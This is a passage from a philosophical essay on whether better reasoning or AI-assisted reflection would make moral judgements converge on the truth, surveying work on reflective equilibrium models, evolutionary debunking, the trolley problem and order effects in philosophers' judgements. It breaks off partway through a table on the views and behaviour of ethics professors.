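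Real people are not much like Caligula, so they might still converge with each other. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, develops a version of Street's view on which a moral judgement is objective to the extent that it holds from different standpoints. He thinks this fits how people talk about ethics. In one experiment he cites, most participants classified both bank robbery to pay for a holiday and first-trimester abortion as moral issues. They treated robbery as objective in 60% to 85% of cases, but abortion in only 15%. In such studies, treating an issue as objective usually means thinking that when two people disagree about it, at least one must be mistaken. Participants could be wrong about which issues are objective. But if ordinary people expect a single answer only where nearly everyone already agrees, few of them will be surprised if ideal judges disagree about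 contested issues.

### Parfit's case for convergence

Parfit was more optimistic. In *On What Matters* (2011), he predicted that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He admitted that if this prediction were false, that would be a serious reason to doubt that the kind of truths he believed in existed.

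Part of Parfit's evidence was that three theories usually thought to conflict could be made to agree. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit argued that everyone has strong impartial reasons to want things to go best, and that no one's personal reasons decisively outweigh these. Everyone could therefore rationally choose the rule consequentialist's principles. He also argued that no other principles pass this Kantian test, and that nobody could reasonably reject the only principles that do. If he is right, all three theories support the same principles.

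The argument relies on Parfit's view that people have reasons to care about certain things whatever they want. Someone who shares Street's view will reject the argument at this first step, because Caligula's own values give him no impartial reasons. Some Kantians also objected that Parfit had removed what was distinctive about Kant to make him agree with the others. The argument also doesn't cover act consequentialists, who judge each act separately by its results and whose theory doesn't converge with those Parfit tries to reconcile.

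Even if Parfit is right, the three groups still have to decide what it means for things to go best. Two people could accept everything he says about the three theories and still disagree about *w*.

### Reflection as a walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill give the most detailed recent case against expecting convergence. They think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can. With its help, each person could run billions of simulations in which versions of her reflect for millions of years. They still doubt that most people would arrive at the correct view and be motivated to act on it. Their position is apparently unusual. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people expect convergence, including some who are quite anti-realist.

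They first argue that existing agreement may be shallow. People with very different values agree that health is good, because it is useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant experience is good for people, will support curing malaria, and so will someone who thinks that satisfied preferences are what count. They may disagree when technology can give each of them exactly what they want. The hedonist's ideal life might become uninterrupted bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

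Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close to each other, but after 100 miles, a small difference in direction will put them far apart. They picture reflection as at least partly a random walk through the space of possible views. People have reflected very little so far, so the fact that their views are close now is weak evidence that they will stay close.

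How far reflection moves people apart depends on whether anything also draws them together. As a simple model, suppose two people start from the same view, and each step of reflection moves each of them one unit in a random direction. After *n* steps, the typical distance between them (the root mean square) is √(2*n*), which is about 14 units after 100 steps and 1,414 after a million. Now suppose each step also takes them both 1% of the way towards the same fixed point. The mean squared distance *D* then settles where *D* = 0.99<sup>2</sup>*D* + 2, which makes the typical distance about 10 units, even if they started thousands of units apart.

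More computing power allows more steps of reasoning. The extra steps drive people apart unless something pulls them towards the same view, and even a weak pull will bring together people who began far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest two things that could pull people towards the truth. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for its rivals, or having good experiences might incline people to believe that those experiences are good. A bias that everyone shares would also pull people together, but towards a mistaken view.

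### Two utilitarians

Their main argument under anti-realism is that ethics has many "free parameters", details that a general theory leaves open. Two people who had converged on classical utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the most pleasure and the least suffering, would still have to agree on which kinds of mind produce pleasure most efficiently and which experiences are best. Some of these experiences may be unlike any that humans have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too weak to lead both people to the same answers.

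In an invented example, two utilitarians are deciding how to use computer hardware that can run conscious minds. They agree that a mind of size *s* has experiences worth *s*<sup>*a*</sup>, but one thinks *a* is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 1.1. The first therefore prefers many tiny minds to one big mind of the same total size, while the second prefers the big mind. If there is only enough hardware for ten of the smallest minds, each person's favourite arrangement has 79% of the maximum value by the other's standard, so each can easily accept the other's choice. If there is enough for a trillion, that figure falls to about 6%. They disagree about *a* by no more than before, but each now thinks the other would waste nearly all the possible value.

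Moorhouse and MacAskill argue separately that if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably seem strange to most people. If believing that an act is wrong necessarily motivates people to avoid it, they may prefer not to find out, just as someone might avoid a lecture on giving to charity. If belief doesn't necessarily motivate them, they may learn the truth and ignore it. This argument is mostly about behaviour. It does little to show that a machine's judgements would be inaccurate, since Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people are more likely to reach the same correct beliefs if realism is true.

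The free-parameter argument could be a bigger problem for realists, although Moorhouse and MacAskill use it only against anti-realists. A realist can say that *a* has a correct value, perhaps 1.03, so at least one of the utilitarians is mistaken. But she then has to explain how anyone could discover that value. No obvious measurement would distinguish an *a* of 1.03 from one of 1.04, and it is hard to imagine an argument that would. Experience doesn't seem to help either, since no one can be both a trillion tiny minds and one enormous mind and compare the two. A naturalist might identify value with something measurable in brains, but the utilitarians could disagree about what to measure. So the argument makes it doubtful that extra reasoning would find correct values for the parameters, though it does not show that there are none.

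A realist can fairly reply that judgements don't have to be perfect to be accurate enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will reach a nearly ideal future, which they think requires getting almost everything right. The hospital's choice is less demanding. Judges who set *w* at 1.1 and 1.2 both give the kidney to A. Shared human sympathies may be strong enough to produce agreement on many questions like this, even if they could never fix *a*. But the doctors who set *w* at 0.5 and 2 are still on opposite sides of 4/3, so those sympathies have not yet led them to agree on who should get the kidney.

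### Choosing how to idealise

Anyone who wants to know what a better version of herself would think must decide how much weight to give to her intuitions and how much to simple principles, which arguments should persuade her, and how far she is willing to move from her present views. Moorhouse and MacAskill count these decisions as further free parameters. Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power, has examined whether anything could settle them if there are no moral facts.

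Full information may not settle ethical disagreements. Carlsmith points out that a fully informed being would be nothing like a well-read human. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. The being says that this is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain it any better to someone so limited. Carlsmith would be inclined to create a world of happy puppies instead. The being may have seen something precious or gone badly wrong, and if anti-realism is true, there is no further fact to check. Another version of him, equally well-informed but having learned things in a different order, might also want something else.

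A person could instead use the procedure she already endorses. But she may be torn between several, and she may be wrong to trust the one she picks. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. She might call its effect brainwashing before she reads it, but she would call it insight afterwards.

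Choosing how to idealise a judge by asking which procedure she would endorse once idealised is circular, because idealising her already requires choosing a procedure. This test also rules out very few procedures, since a thoroughly brainwashed judge would endorse the brainwashing.

Carlsmith concludes that no idealised self has automatic authority over the actual person. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject it. He still thinks that such selves can be useful advisers, and that many of them may agree about a good deal, since none of the plausible idealised versions of Carlsmith wants to torture cats, for example.

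A machine could give the doctors this kind of advice. Suppose it simulated a thousand ways the doctor at 0.5 might reflect, with different books, experiences and methods of reasoning, and she ended up with a *w* above 4/3 in 950 of them. She would have a good reason to reconsider giving the kidney to A, although she could still decide that she had reflected better in the other 50. If 500 ended up on each side, she would learn that her view depended heavily on how she reflected, and the simulations would not help her choose.

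## Does making moral beliefs more coherent bring them closer to the truth?

Anyone who wants a machine to simulate how a doctor might reflect has to specify what reflecting involves. The usual answer in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting moral principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit each other. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted people to start from *considered judgements*, which they make in circumstances suited to moral deliberation, and then look for principles that explain and extend them. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments for each. A computer could do much of this, because it can search thousands of beliefs for conflicts and compare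 ways of removing them.

Consistency can require someone to give up a belief without determining which one. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone believes that it is right to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. She also believes that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley, and that only the number of deaths matters. If only the number matters, pushing the man is right, so her second and third beliefs contradict each other. She can become consistent either by dropping the second and accepting that she should push him, or by dropping the third and accepting that something besides the number of deaths matters.

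If there is a truth about the man on the bridge, only one of these changes leads to it. If pushing him is wrong and she drops her second belief, she replaces a true belief with a false one and keeps the false principle that led her to do so. Her beliefs are then consistent, but more of them are false than when they contradicted each other.

### A score for coherence

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into something a computer can run. Their model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, together with their negations and the valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments, *C*, are the sentences she accepts. They cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contradict each other less directly. Her theory, *T*, is a consistent set of principles from the same list. *C*<sub>0</sub> stands for the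 commitments she started with. The model scores every combination of commitments and theory:

*Z* = α<sub>A</sub> · A(*C*, *T*) + α<sub>S</sub> · S(*T*) + α<sub>F</sub> · F(*C* | *C*<sub>0</sub>)

A stands for *account*, which measures how closely her commitments match what the theory implies. It falls if she accepts something that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and falls a little if the theory implies something she hasn't yet accepted. S stands for *systematicity*, which is high when a few principles imply many sentences. F stands for *faithfulness*, which falls when she denies or abandons commitments she began with, but not when she adds new ones. Each measure is at most 1, and the three weights, written as α, add up to 1.

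The adjustment has two steps:

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest *Z*.
2. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest *Z*.

The computer repeats these steps until neither changes anything. If options tie, it keeps the current one if that is among them and otherwise picks at random. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and that *Z* never falls. The process may stop before *Z* reaches its highest possible value, because each step changes only the person's commitments or only her theory. In a *full equilibrium*, *Z* is as high as possible and her commitments are exactly what her theory implies.

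Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the model to four sentences based on a paper by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person, and have her executed, to save five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push the man off the bridge to save five.
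4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The person starts with the first three sentences, which are consistent with each other. The fourth implies the first and third but contradicts the second. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In the first step, she adopts the fourth sentence as her whole theory, which gives a *Z* of about 0.94. In the second step, she accepts everything it implies, including that diverting the trolley is wrong, and *Z* rises to about 0.99. If she had kept her three original judgements as three separate principles, *Z* would have been only about 0.91.

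Many people would say that all three of her original judgements were true. If so, her score has gone up even though she has gone from three true beliefs to two true and two false ones. Thomson would have disagreed. She defended diverting the trolley for many years but argued in 2008 that the bystander may not do it. We can't tell from the score who is right, because *Z* contains no term for truth. The closest term is faithfulness, which ties the result to what the person believed at first, but this helps only if those beliefs were mostly true.

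The result also depends on the weights. If they are 0.45 for account, 0.05 for systematicity and 0.50 for faithfulness, keeping all three judgements scores about 0.99 and giving up the second scores about 0.97, so she still believes that she may divert the trolley. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the right weights might be part of the method itself, might depend on the topic, or might be up to the person. A faster computer can find the best view for any set of weights, but the model doesn't include a way to choose the weights.

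### Where different people end up

Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the method seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath developed a related objection in 2010. They grant, for the sake of argument, that any one person would always reach the same equilibrium, but they deny that people with different starting points would agree. This counts against the method if, as they suggest, a good way of investigating a subject should lead rational people who follow it perfectly to the same view.

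Kelly and McGrath conclude that people should start from the judgements they are justified in holding, not from those they have merely considered carefully. This would exclude many prejudices, but someone would first have to work out which judgements are justified. If the doctors who set *w* at 0.5 and 2 each think their own figure is justified, they will still start from different figures.

Freivogel tested the objection by simulation. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences and their negations, and gave two imaginary people random starting commitments in each. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. In 77% of these, the person could reach only one. In the rest, she could reach different ones from the same starting beliefs and weights, depending on how she broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one possible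 full equilibrium, and in 27% of those pairs it was the same for both.

People more often moved closer together without agreeing completely. Two sets of beliefs are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both people could reach full equilibrium, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Part of this increase came from people whose initial beliefs were inconsistent, because a set of beliefs that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other set.

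These figures limit how reliably coherence can lead to the truth. At the end, 69% of the pairs were incompatible. If the sentences had been about real moral questions with true answers, at least one person in each of those pairs would have held a false belief despite being in full equilibrium, since two people who contradict each other can't both be right. The compatible pairs could have been wrong as well.

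The increase in agreement also depended on the weights, as the table shows.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

Freivogel thinks that a preference for systematic theories explains most of the agreement, because only a few theories are simple and also imply a lot. This preference leads people towards the moral truth if that truth is simple, but leads them away from it together if morality consists of several independent duties.

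Critics also say that the method could justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each. In a typical set, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different endpoints, so the method did rule out most views. However, for every sentence in all 30 sets, at least one endpoint included it and at least one included its negation. Someone could therefore have defended either answer to any single question from a position of full equilibrium. Freivogel replies that people who discovered such disagreement would have a reason to keep revising. His model cannot show where that would lead, because the people in it never learn what others think.

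Freivogel mentions a detailed application of the method that would need more than a hundred sentences, rather than seven. That many sentences allow over 3<sup>100</sup> sets of commitments, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. A machine that checked 10<sup>15</sup> sets per second would need more than 10<sup>25</sup> years, though it could save time by changing one belief at a time. More computing power would help with the search, but Freivogel expects larger problems to produce more ties, and therefore more endpoints.

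In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original model with three variants over a wide range of weights and problem sizes. All four were good at producing consistent views, but a rather low share of their endpoints were full equilibria. The results depended so much on the weights and problem sizes that Freivogel and Cacean could not say in general how well any version works. The percentages in Freivogel's earlier study are therefore not estimates of how often real people would agree.

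### Starting from the same place

Even people who start with the same beliefs may not end up agreeing. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated ten people who consider cases one at a time. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. Each person's principle consists of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. When a person's intuition about a case clashes with her principle, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change the typical case or the limit.

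Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the simulation so that everyone would reach their own equilibrium. When the ten people started with different principles, they ended up with nearly ten different ones. Those who started with the same principle converged more, but could still drift apart if they resolved clashes differently. They converged most when they also considered the cases in the same order, used the same strategy for clashes, had the same number of intuitions and agreed on which features mattered most, though real people rarely have so much in common.

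In these simulations, people with more intuitions disagreed more, because each intuition was another possible clash with a principle. So if a machine collected thousands of intuitions from two doctors and helped each doctor accommodate her own, they might disagree more. The machine could prevent this by making both doctors resolve every clash by the same rule, but then they would agree only because someone had chosen that rule.

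Real people also talk to each other. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which people announce their verdicts to those they are connected to. These verdicts work like legal precedents. When someone's intuition and principle conflict, other people's verdicts can determine which one they follow. The more connections there were, the more likely the group was to settle on the same principle.

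The principle they settle on can depend on who decides first. Suppose the doctor at 2 decides a few difficult kidney cases and the others follow her when they are torn. The hospital may end up with a high *w*, but it might have ended up with a low one if the doctor at 0.5 had gone first. Either way, the doctors would agree and have coherent views, so their agreement would be poor evidence that they had found the right *w*.

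Folke Tersman, whose paper Brun and colleagues also discuss, argues that a judgement isn't a considered judgement if someone equally competent rejects it, so people should exclude it before they begin. This removes many of the differences that would otherwise keep people from agreeing. But Tersman accepts that with fewer inputs, more theories will fit. The two doctors would keep only the verdicts they share, and those fit every *w* from 0.5 to 2.

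### What evidence would have to do

Bayesian reasoning shows more exactly when people with different starting points should come to agree. Brun and colleagues describe an account by Finnur Dellsén that links Bayesian reasoning to reflective equilibrium. Roughly, a person is in equilibrium if her degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory that those degrees of belief support best.

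Suppose Ann and Ben consider only two moral views. The first is that only the number of lives saved matters, and the second is that people have a right not to be killed to save others. Ann thinks the first is three times as likely as the second, and Ben thinks the reverse, so their odds are 3:1 and 1:3. By Bayes' theorem, each should respond to a new observation by multiplying their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the first view is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

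If the observation is equally probable on both views, the ratio is 1 and neither person's odds change. After a million such observations, their odds would still be 3:1 and 1:3, however fast a computer processed them. Now suppose they make three independent observations and agree that each is ten times as likely if only numbers matter. Both multiply their odds by 10 × 10 × 10. Ann's become 3000:1 and Ben's about 333:1, so both are more than 99% sure that only numbers matter.

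In science, measurements often do this. In ethics, it is less clear what could, though ordinary facts are one candidate. Brun and colleagues report an example from Manuel Cordes about the British legal principle that courts should not re-examine a case they have decided. DNA testing gave people a reason to abandon this principle, because it could show that an acquitted person was guilty. But these facts changed people's moral principles only because they already thought it important to convict the guilty. Someone who thought the security of a final verdict mattered more could have accepted the same facts and kept the principle.

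Proofs are another candidate, and computers are good at finding them. If a computer proved that Ben's view contradicted itself, he would have to give it up, which no ordinary observation could force him to do. This is probably the clearest way for computing power to correct moral beliefs. But it works only on views that contradict themselves, and Ben may be able to fix his with a small change.

Most philosophers rely on intuitions. Ben might say that the widespread feeling that it is wrong to push the man is ten times more likely if pushing him is wrong than if it isn't. Ann might reply that people would have this feeling anyway because of how they evolved or grew up, so it is equally likely either way. They agree about what people feel but not about whether it is evidence, so more surveys of moral intuitions would not help.

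Agreement among careful thinkers might also count as evidence, if they reached their views independently. If all three took the view from the same teacher, their agreement counts as only one observation. In the example, Ann's odds would then rise to 30:1 and Ben's to 10:3, so Ben would still have considerable doubts. For the same reason, a thousand simulated reasoners who share a starting bias provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

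McPherson's *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015) argues that reflective equilibrium is meant to describe people's moral sensibilities, and doesn't show whether they have moral knowledge or explain how they could. This seems right if intuitions are the only evidence and nothing shows that they are reliable. Someone who already had good evidence that their intuitions were reliable could still use the method to learn more from them.

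### Where intuitions come from

Sharon Street argues that realists have no good explanation of why moral intuitions would be reliable. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the claim that evolution has greatly influenced what people value. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children left more descendants than those who thought they should abandon them. Similar explanations cover the beliefs that people should return favours and that they have reason to avoid what is painful. Street asks how such beliefs relate to the independent moral truths that realists believe in.

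If the evolutionary pressures that shaped people's moral beliefs are unrelated to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had led people to the truth. Street compares this to a sailor bound for Bermuda who lets the wind and tide determine his course. He might arrive, but he has no reason to expect it.

Realists can say instead that evolution favoured people who could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who value their children look after them, which explains why such parents had more surviving descendants. Saying that children really are valuable, and that these parents had noticed, adds nothing to the explanation.

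Reflection doesn't solve the problem, in her view, because people test each evaluative judgement against others, and evolution has influenced those too. Reflective equilibrium could even make matters worse. Suppose evolution has pushed most of someone's moral beliefs in the same wrong direction, but a few true ones survive. The true beliefs will fit badly with the rest, so a person who wants a simple theory will tend to drop them, and a faster machine would find and drop them sooner.

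Realists have answered Street in several ways. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. T. M. Scanlon's version of realism may not need such tracking, but *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that his view escapes Street's original dilemma only to face another version of it.

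*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, describes another common reply, that the argument proves too much. Evolution also influenced what people regard as good reasons for *belief*. If this undermines realism about moral reasons, it should undermine realism about reasons for belief as well, but few people think that what the evidence supports depends on their attitudes. Street can answer that the cases differ. An ancestor who reasoned badly about where the lions were was likely to get eaten, but it is hard to see how detecting independent moral truths would have helped anyone survive. The original reply still has some force, since reasoning well about lions doesn't require any beliefs about the nature of reasons.

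The argument is aimed at realists. Street holds that anti-realist theories can easily accommodate the influence of evolution, because if moral truth depends on what people value, it doesn't matter that evolution shaped those values. On Street's own view, a doctor who makes her values coherent does get closer to the truth about what she should do.

### Can reason correct evolved intuitions?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept much of Street's argument but think it does not apply to one kind of moral belief. In 2012 they wrote that people evolved a general ability to reason because it helped them survive, and have since used it for things that had no survival value, such as advanced mathematics. The same ability may let people grasp moral truths.

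De Lazari-Radek and Singer's main example is a principle from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that the good of one person matters no more, from an impartial point of view, than the good of any other. Evolution would be unlikely to produce this belief directly, because it tends to favour people who put themselves, their relatives and their allies first. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest trusting an intuition more if it survives careful reflection, if other careful thinkers reach it independently, and if it isn't a belief that evolution or some other process would produce whether or not it was true. They think Sidgwick's principle passes these tests and egoism fails them.

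This could settle the opening example. Singer has argued elsewhere that people recoil from pushing the man because, for most of human history, people could harm each other only at close range. They did not evolve a comparable reaction to flipping a railway switch. If this explanation undermines the belief that pushing is wrong, the woman should drop that belief and keep the belief that numbers matter. Ben could answer that she already believed it wrong to use someone as a tool, and that the evolutionary story explains how strongly she reacts but doesn't show that this belief is false.

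If the reply is right and people discovered impartiality by reasoning, a better reasoner might discover further moral truths, which would support the claim about computing power. But nobody has an agreed way to check whether a moral principle is self-evident, in the way that mathematicians can check each other's proofs line by line. Impartiality might also have a cultural explanation. For instance, societies that taught kindness to strangers might have traded and formed alliances more easily.

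The principle also leaves open what a person's good consists in, since it requires only that everyone's good count equally. Someone who adds that pleasure is good and pain is bad is relying on beliefs that have an obvious evolutionary explanation. The principle doesn't determine *w* either, just as Railton's equal counting of interests didn't.

### Does a coherent machine have to be ethical?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence with complicated goals would have some tendency to become ethical simply by making its goals coherent.

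Petersen's example is a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips. This goal is vaguer than it looks. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap on first use. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out what its goal is. Petersen argues that if the machine revises its final goal to serve some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no such standard, the revision is arbitrary. He suggests that the standard could be overall coherence among beliefs and goals, which is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

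Coherence then has to extend over time, because a machine that plans to do something tomorrow needs its future self to cooperate. It is usually clear who a human's future self is, but software can copy itself, exchange memories and rewrite its own personality, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same individual. Petersen concludes that the machine would see no sharp line between its future self and another agent that carries on its goals, or between its past self and earlier agents whose goals it carries on. Those earlier agents include its designers, who presumably wanted paperclips that people could use, which requires that people and some paper still exist. The designers' goals in turn connect to those of everyone else. Petersen thinks a machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethics.

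The first part of the argument is plausible, since a machine that has to interpret a vague instruction has good reason to find out what its designers meant. But it can know what they wanted without wanting it too. A woman may know that her parents raised her to take over the family farm and become a musician instead, without being incoherent. The machine could likewise treat its designers' wishes as information about where its goal came from.

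The step about blurred boundaries is also weak. There is no sharp line between day and night, but people can still prefer to work by day. A machine could coherently care a great deal about programs very similar to itself, less about distant copies and not at all about human beings, and more thinking wouldn't necessarily change that. Petersen mentions Gibbard's objection that a Caligula could be perfectly coherent. He hopes that a superintelligence's beliefs about personal identity would keep it from becoming one, but Caligula could accept that the boundaries between people are blurred and go on torturing them.

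Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, partly because his argument needs several claims to be true together. If the six main steps in his summary were independent and each 82% likely, the chance that all six are true would be about 30%. He also admits that the argument doesn't cover a machine with a simple goal. If programmers could specify one type of paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, the machine would have nothing to work out about its goal and might never consider what anyone else wanted.

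Suppose he is right and a machine does try to make everyone's goals cohere. At the hospital, patients A and B both want the kidney, and two doctors disagree about waiting time. The machine could propose a compromise *w* of 1.2, which would give the kidney to A, or of 1.5, which would give it to B. It could apply either figure consistently to every patient on the list.

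## Do more intelligent or better trained people make better moral judgements?

People differ widely in how well they reason and how long they have studied ethics, so comparing them might show whether better reasoning makes moral judgements more accurate. But researchers cannot score those judgements directly, because there is no agreed set of correct answers and substitutes such as majority opinion have their own faults. Instead, they treat a judgement as suspect if it changes with the order or wording of the questions, if it keeps favouring the side the person was already on, or if equally qualified people reject it.

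These tests can only count against a judge. Street's coherent Caligula would presumably recommend torture in whatever order anyone asked him about it.

### The order of the questions

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with academics in other subjects and with people outside universities. Participants rated how good or bad it was, in the trolley problem, to divert the trolley and to push the man. Among philosophers, 73% of those who read about the push first gave both acts the same rating, compared with 54% of those who read about the diversion first. The figures for people outside universities were 68% and 53%, so philosophical training had not made judgements less dependent on the order of the cases. For the 91 respondents who had a doctorate in philosophy and specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 75%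 and 50%.

The order matters because people's verdict on pushing is fairly firm and their verdict on diverting is not. People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the diversion too, but approving of the diversion first doesn't usually lead them to approve of the push.

The 19-point gap suggests that at least 19% of philosophers would have compared the acts differently if they had seen them in the other order. If there is a right answer, those philosophers give a wrong one in at least one order. The rest may give the same answer in both orders, but that answer could still be wrong.

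The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read about the diversion first, against 46% if they had read about the push first. The figure was 70% when the order of a second pair of cases also favoured treating similar acts differently, and 28% when both orders favoured treating them alike. Schwitzgebel thinks many philosophers had chosen a principle to justify verdicts that the order had already influenced.

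Fitting principles to verdicts is part of reflective equilibrium, so it isn't a mistake in itself, but the verdicts may depend on the order in which a philosopher reads the cases. A computer could find the principle that best fits her judgements much faster than she could, but it might have found a different one if she had read the cases in another order.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the order effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first case rose from 49 to 98 seconds. The extra thought changed people's views, since 39% of those told to reflect rated the two acts equally,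 compared with 54% of the others, but the order effect was no smaller.

Expertise didn't help either. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the acts equally when the diversion came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but there is no sign that their judgements were more stable. Philosophers who said they already had a settled opinion on the trolley problem were no more stable. The earlier effect on principles did not reappear, as about 60% of philosophers endorsed double effect whichever case came first. This makes the earlier result about principles much less secure than the one about cases.

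Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that people may learn something from the first case that rightly changes how they see the second. This could explain some of the shift among beginners, but it is less likely to explain the shift among philosophers, 77% of whom said in the later study that they already knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine.

### Saving and dying

The later study also included a case in which an unusual disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. People can reasonably disagree about whether to gamble, but their answer shouldn't depend on whether the certain option is described as 200 people being saved or as 600 dying, because the outcome is the same.

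When the wording was about deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it was about lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. So at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently with the other wording. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the choices reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same pattern should then have appeared when participants read a second case of this kind with the opposite wording. Instead, the answers to the second case moved closer to an even split.

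Later evidence is slightly more favourable to philosophers. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a preregistered experiment that tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects. Framing influenced both groups overall. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that will draw it towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed, while the philosophers showed no significant difference. One of the experimenters acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that this result would not survive a correction for testing several effects.

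### Intelligence and moral views

Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did better than others on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a right answer and a tempting wrong one. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The instability of philosophers' moral judgements therefore doesn't come from a general inability to reason carefully.

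Scores on tests of reflection are related to moral views. Nick Byrd found that philosophers who made more reasoning errors tended towards certain philosophical positions. In 2019, Byrd and Paul Conway reported that people in general who did well on arithmetic problems were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while those who did well on logical problems were both more concerned about outcomes and more reluctant to cause harm. So reflection doesn't simply make people utilitarian, and people can also give the utilitarian answer without much reflection. In 2011, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found that people who approved of such sacrifices scored higher on measures of psychopathic traits, perhaps because the thought of pushing someone to his death bothered them less.

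Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale followed 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 were more likely at 30 to oppose racism and to support women going out to work. This is weaker evidence for the claim about computing power than it may look, especially to someone who shares those attitudes. Education explained part of the link, and intelligent children may simply be better at picking up the views of educated people around them. In the early twentieth century, many highly educated people in Britain and America supported eugenics, so a similar study then might have found that intelligent children grew up to favour it.

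### What ethicists think and do

Training in ethics might improve people's views even if it doesn't make them steadier. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at universities in five American states for *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), published in 2014 as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. The table gives some of the results.

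| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
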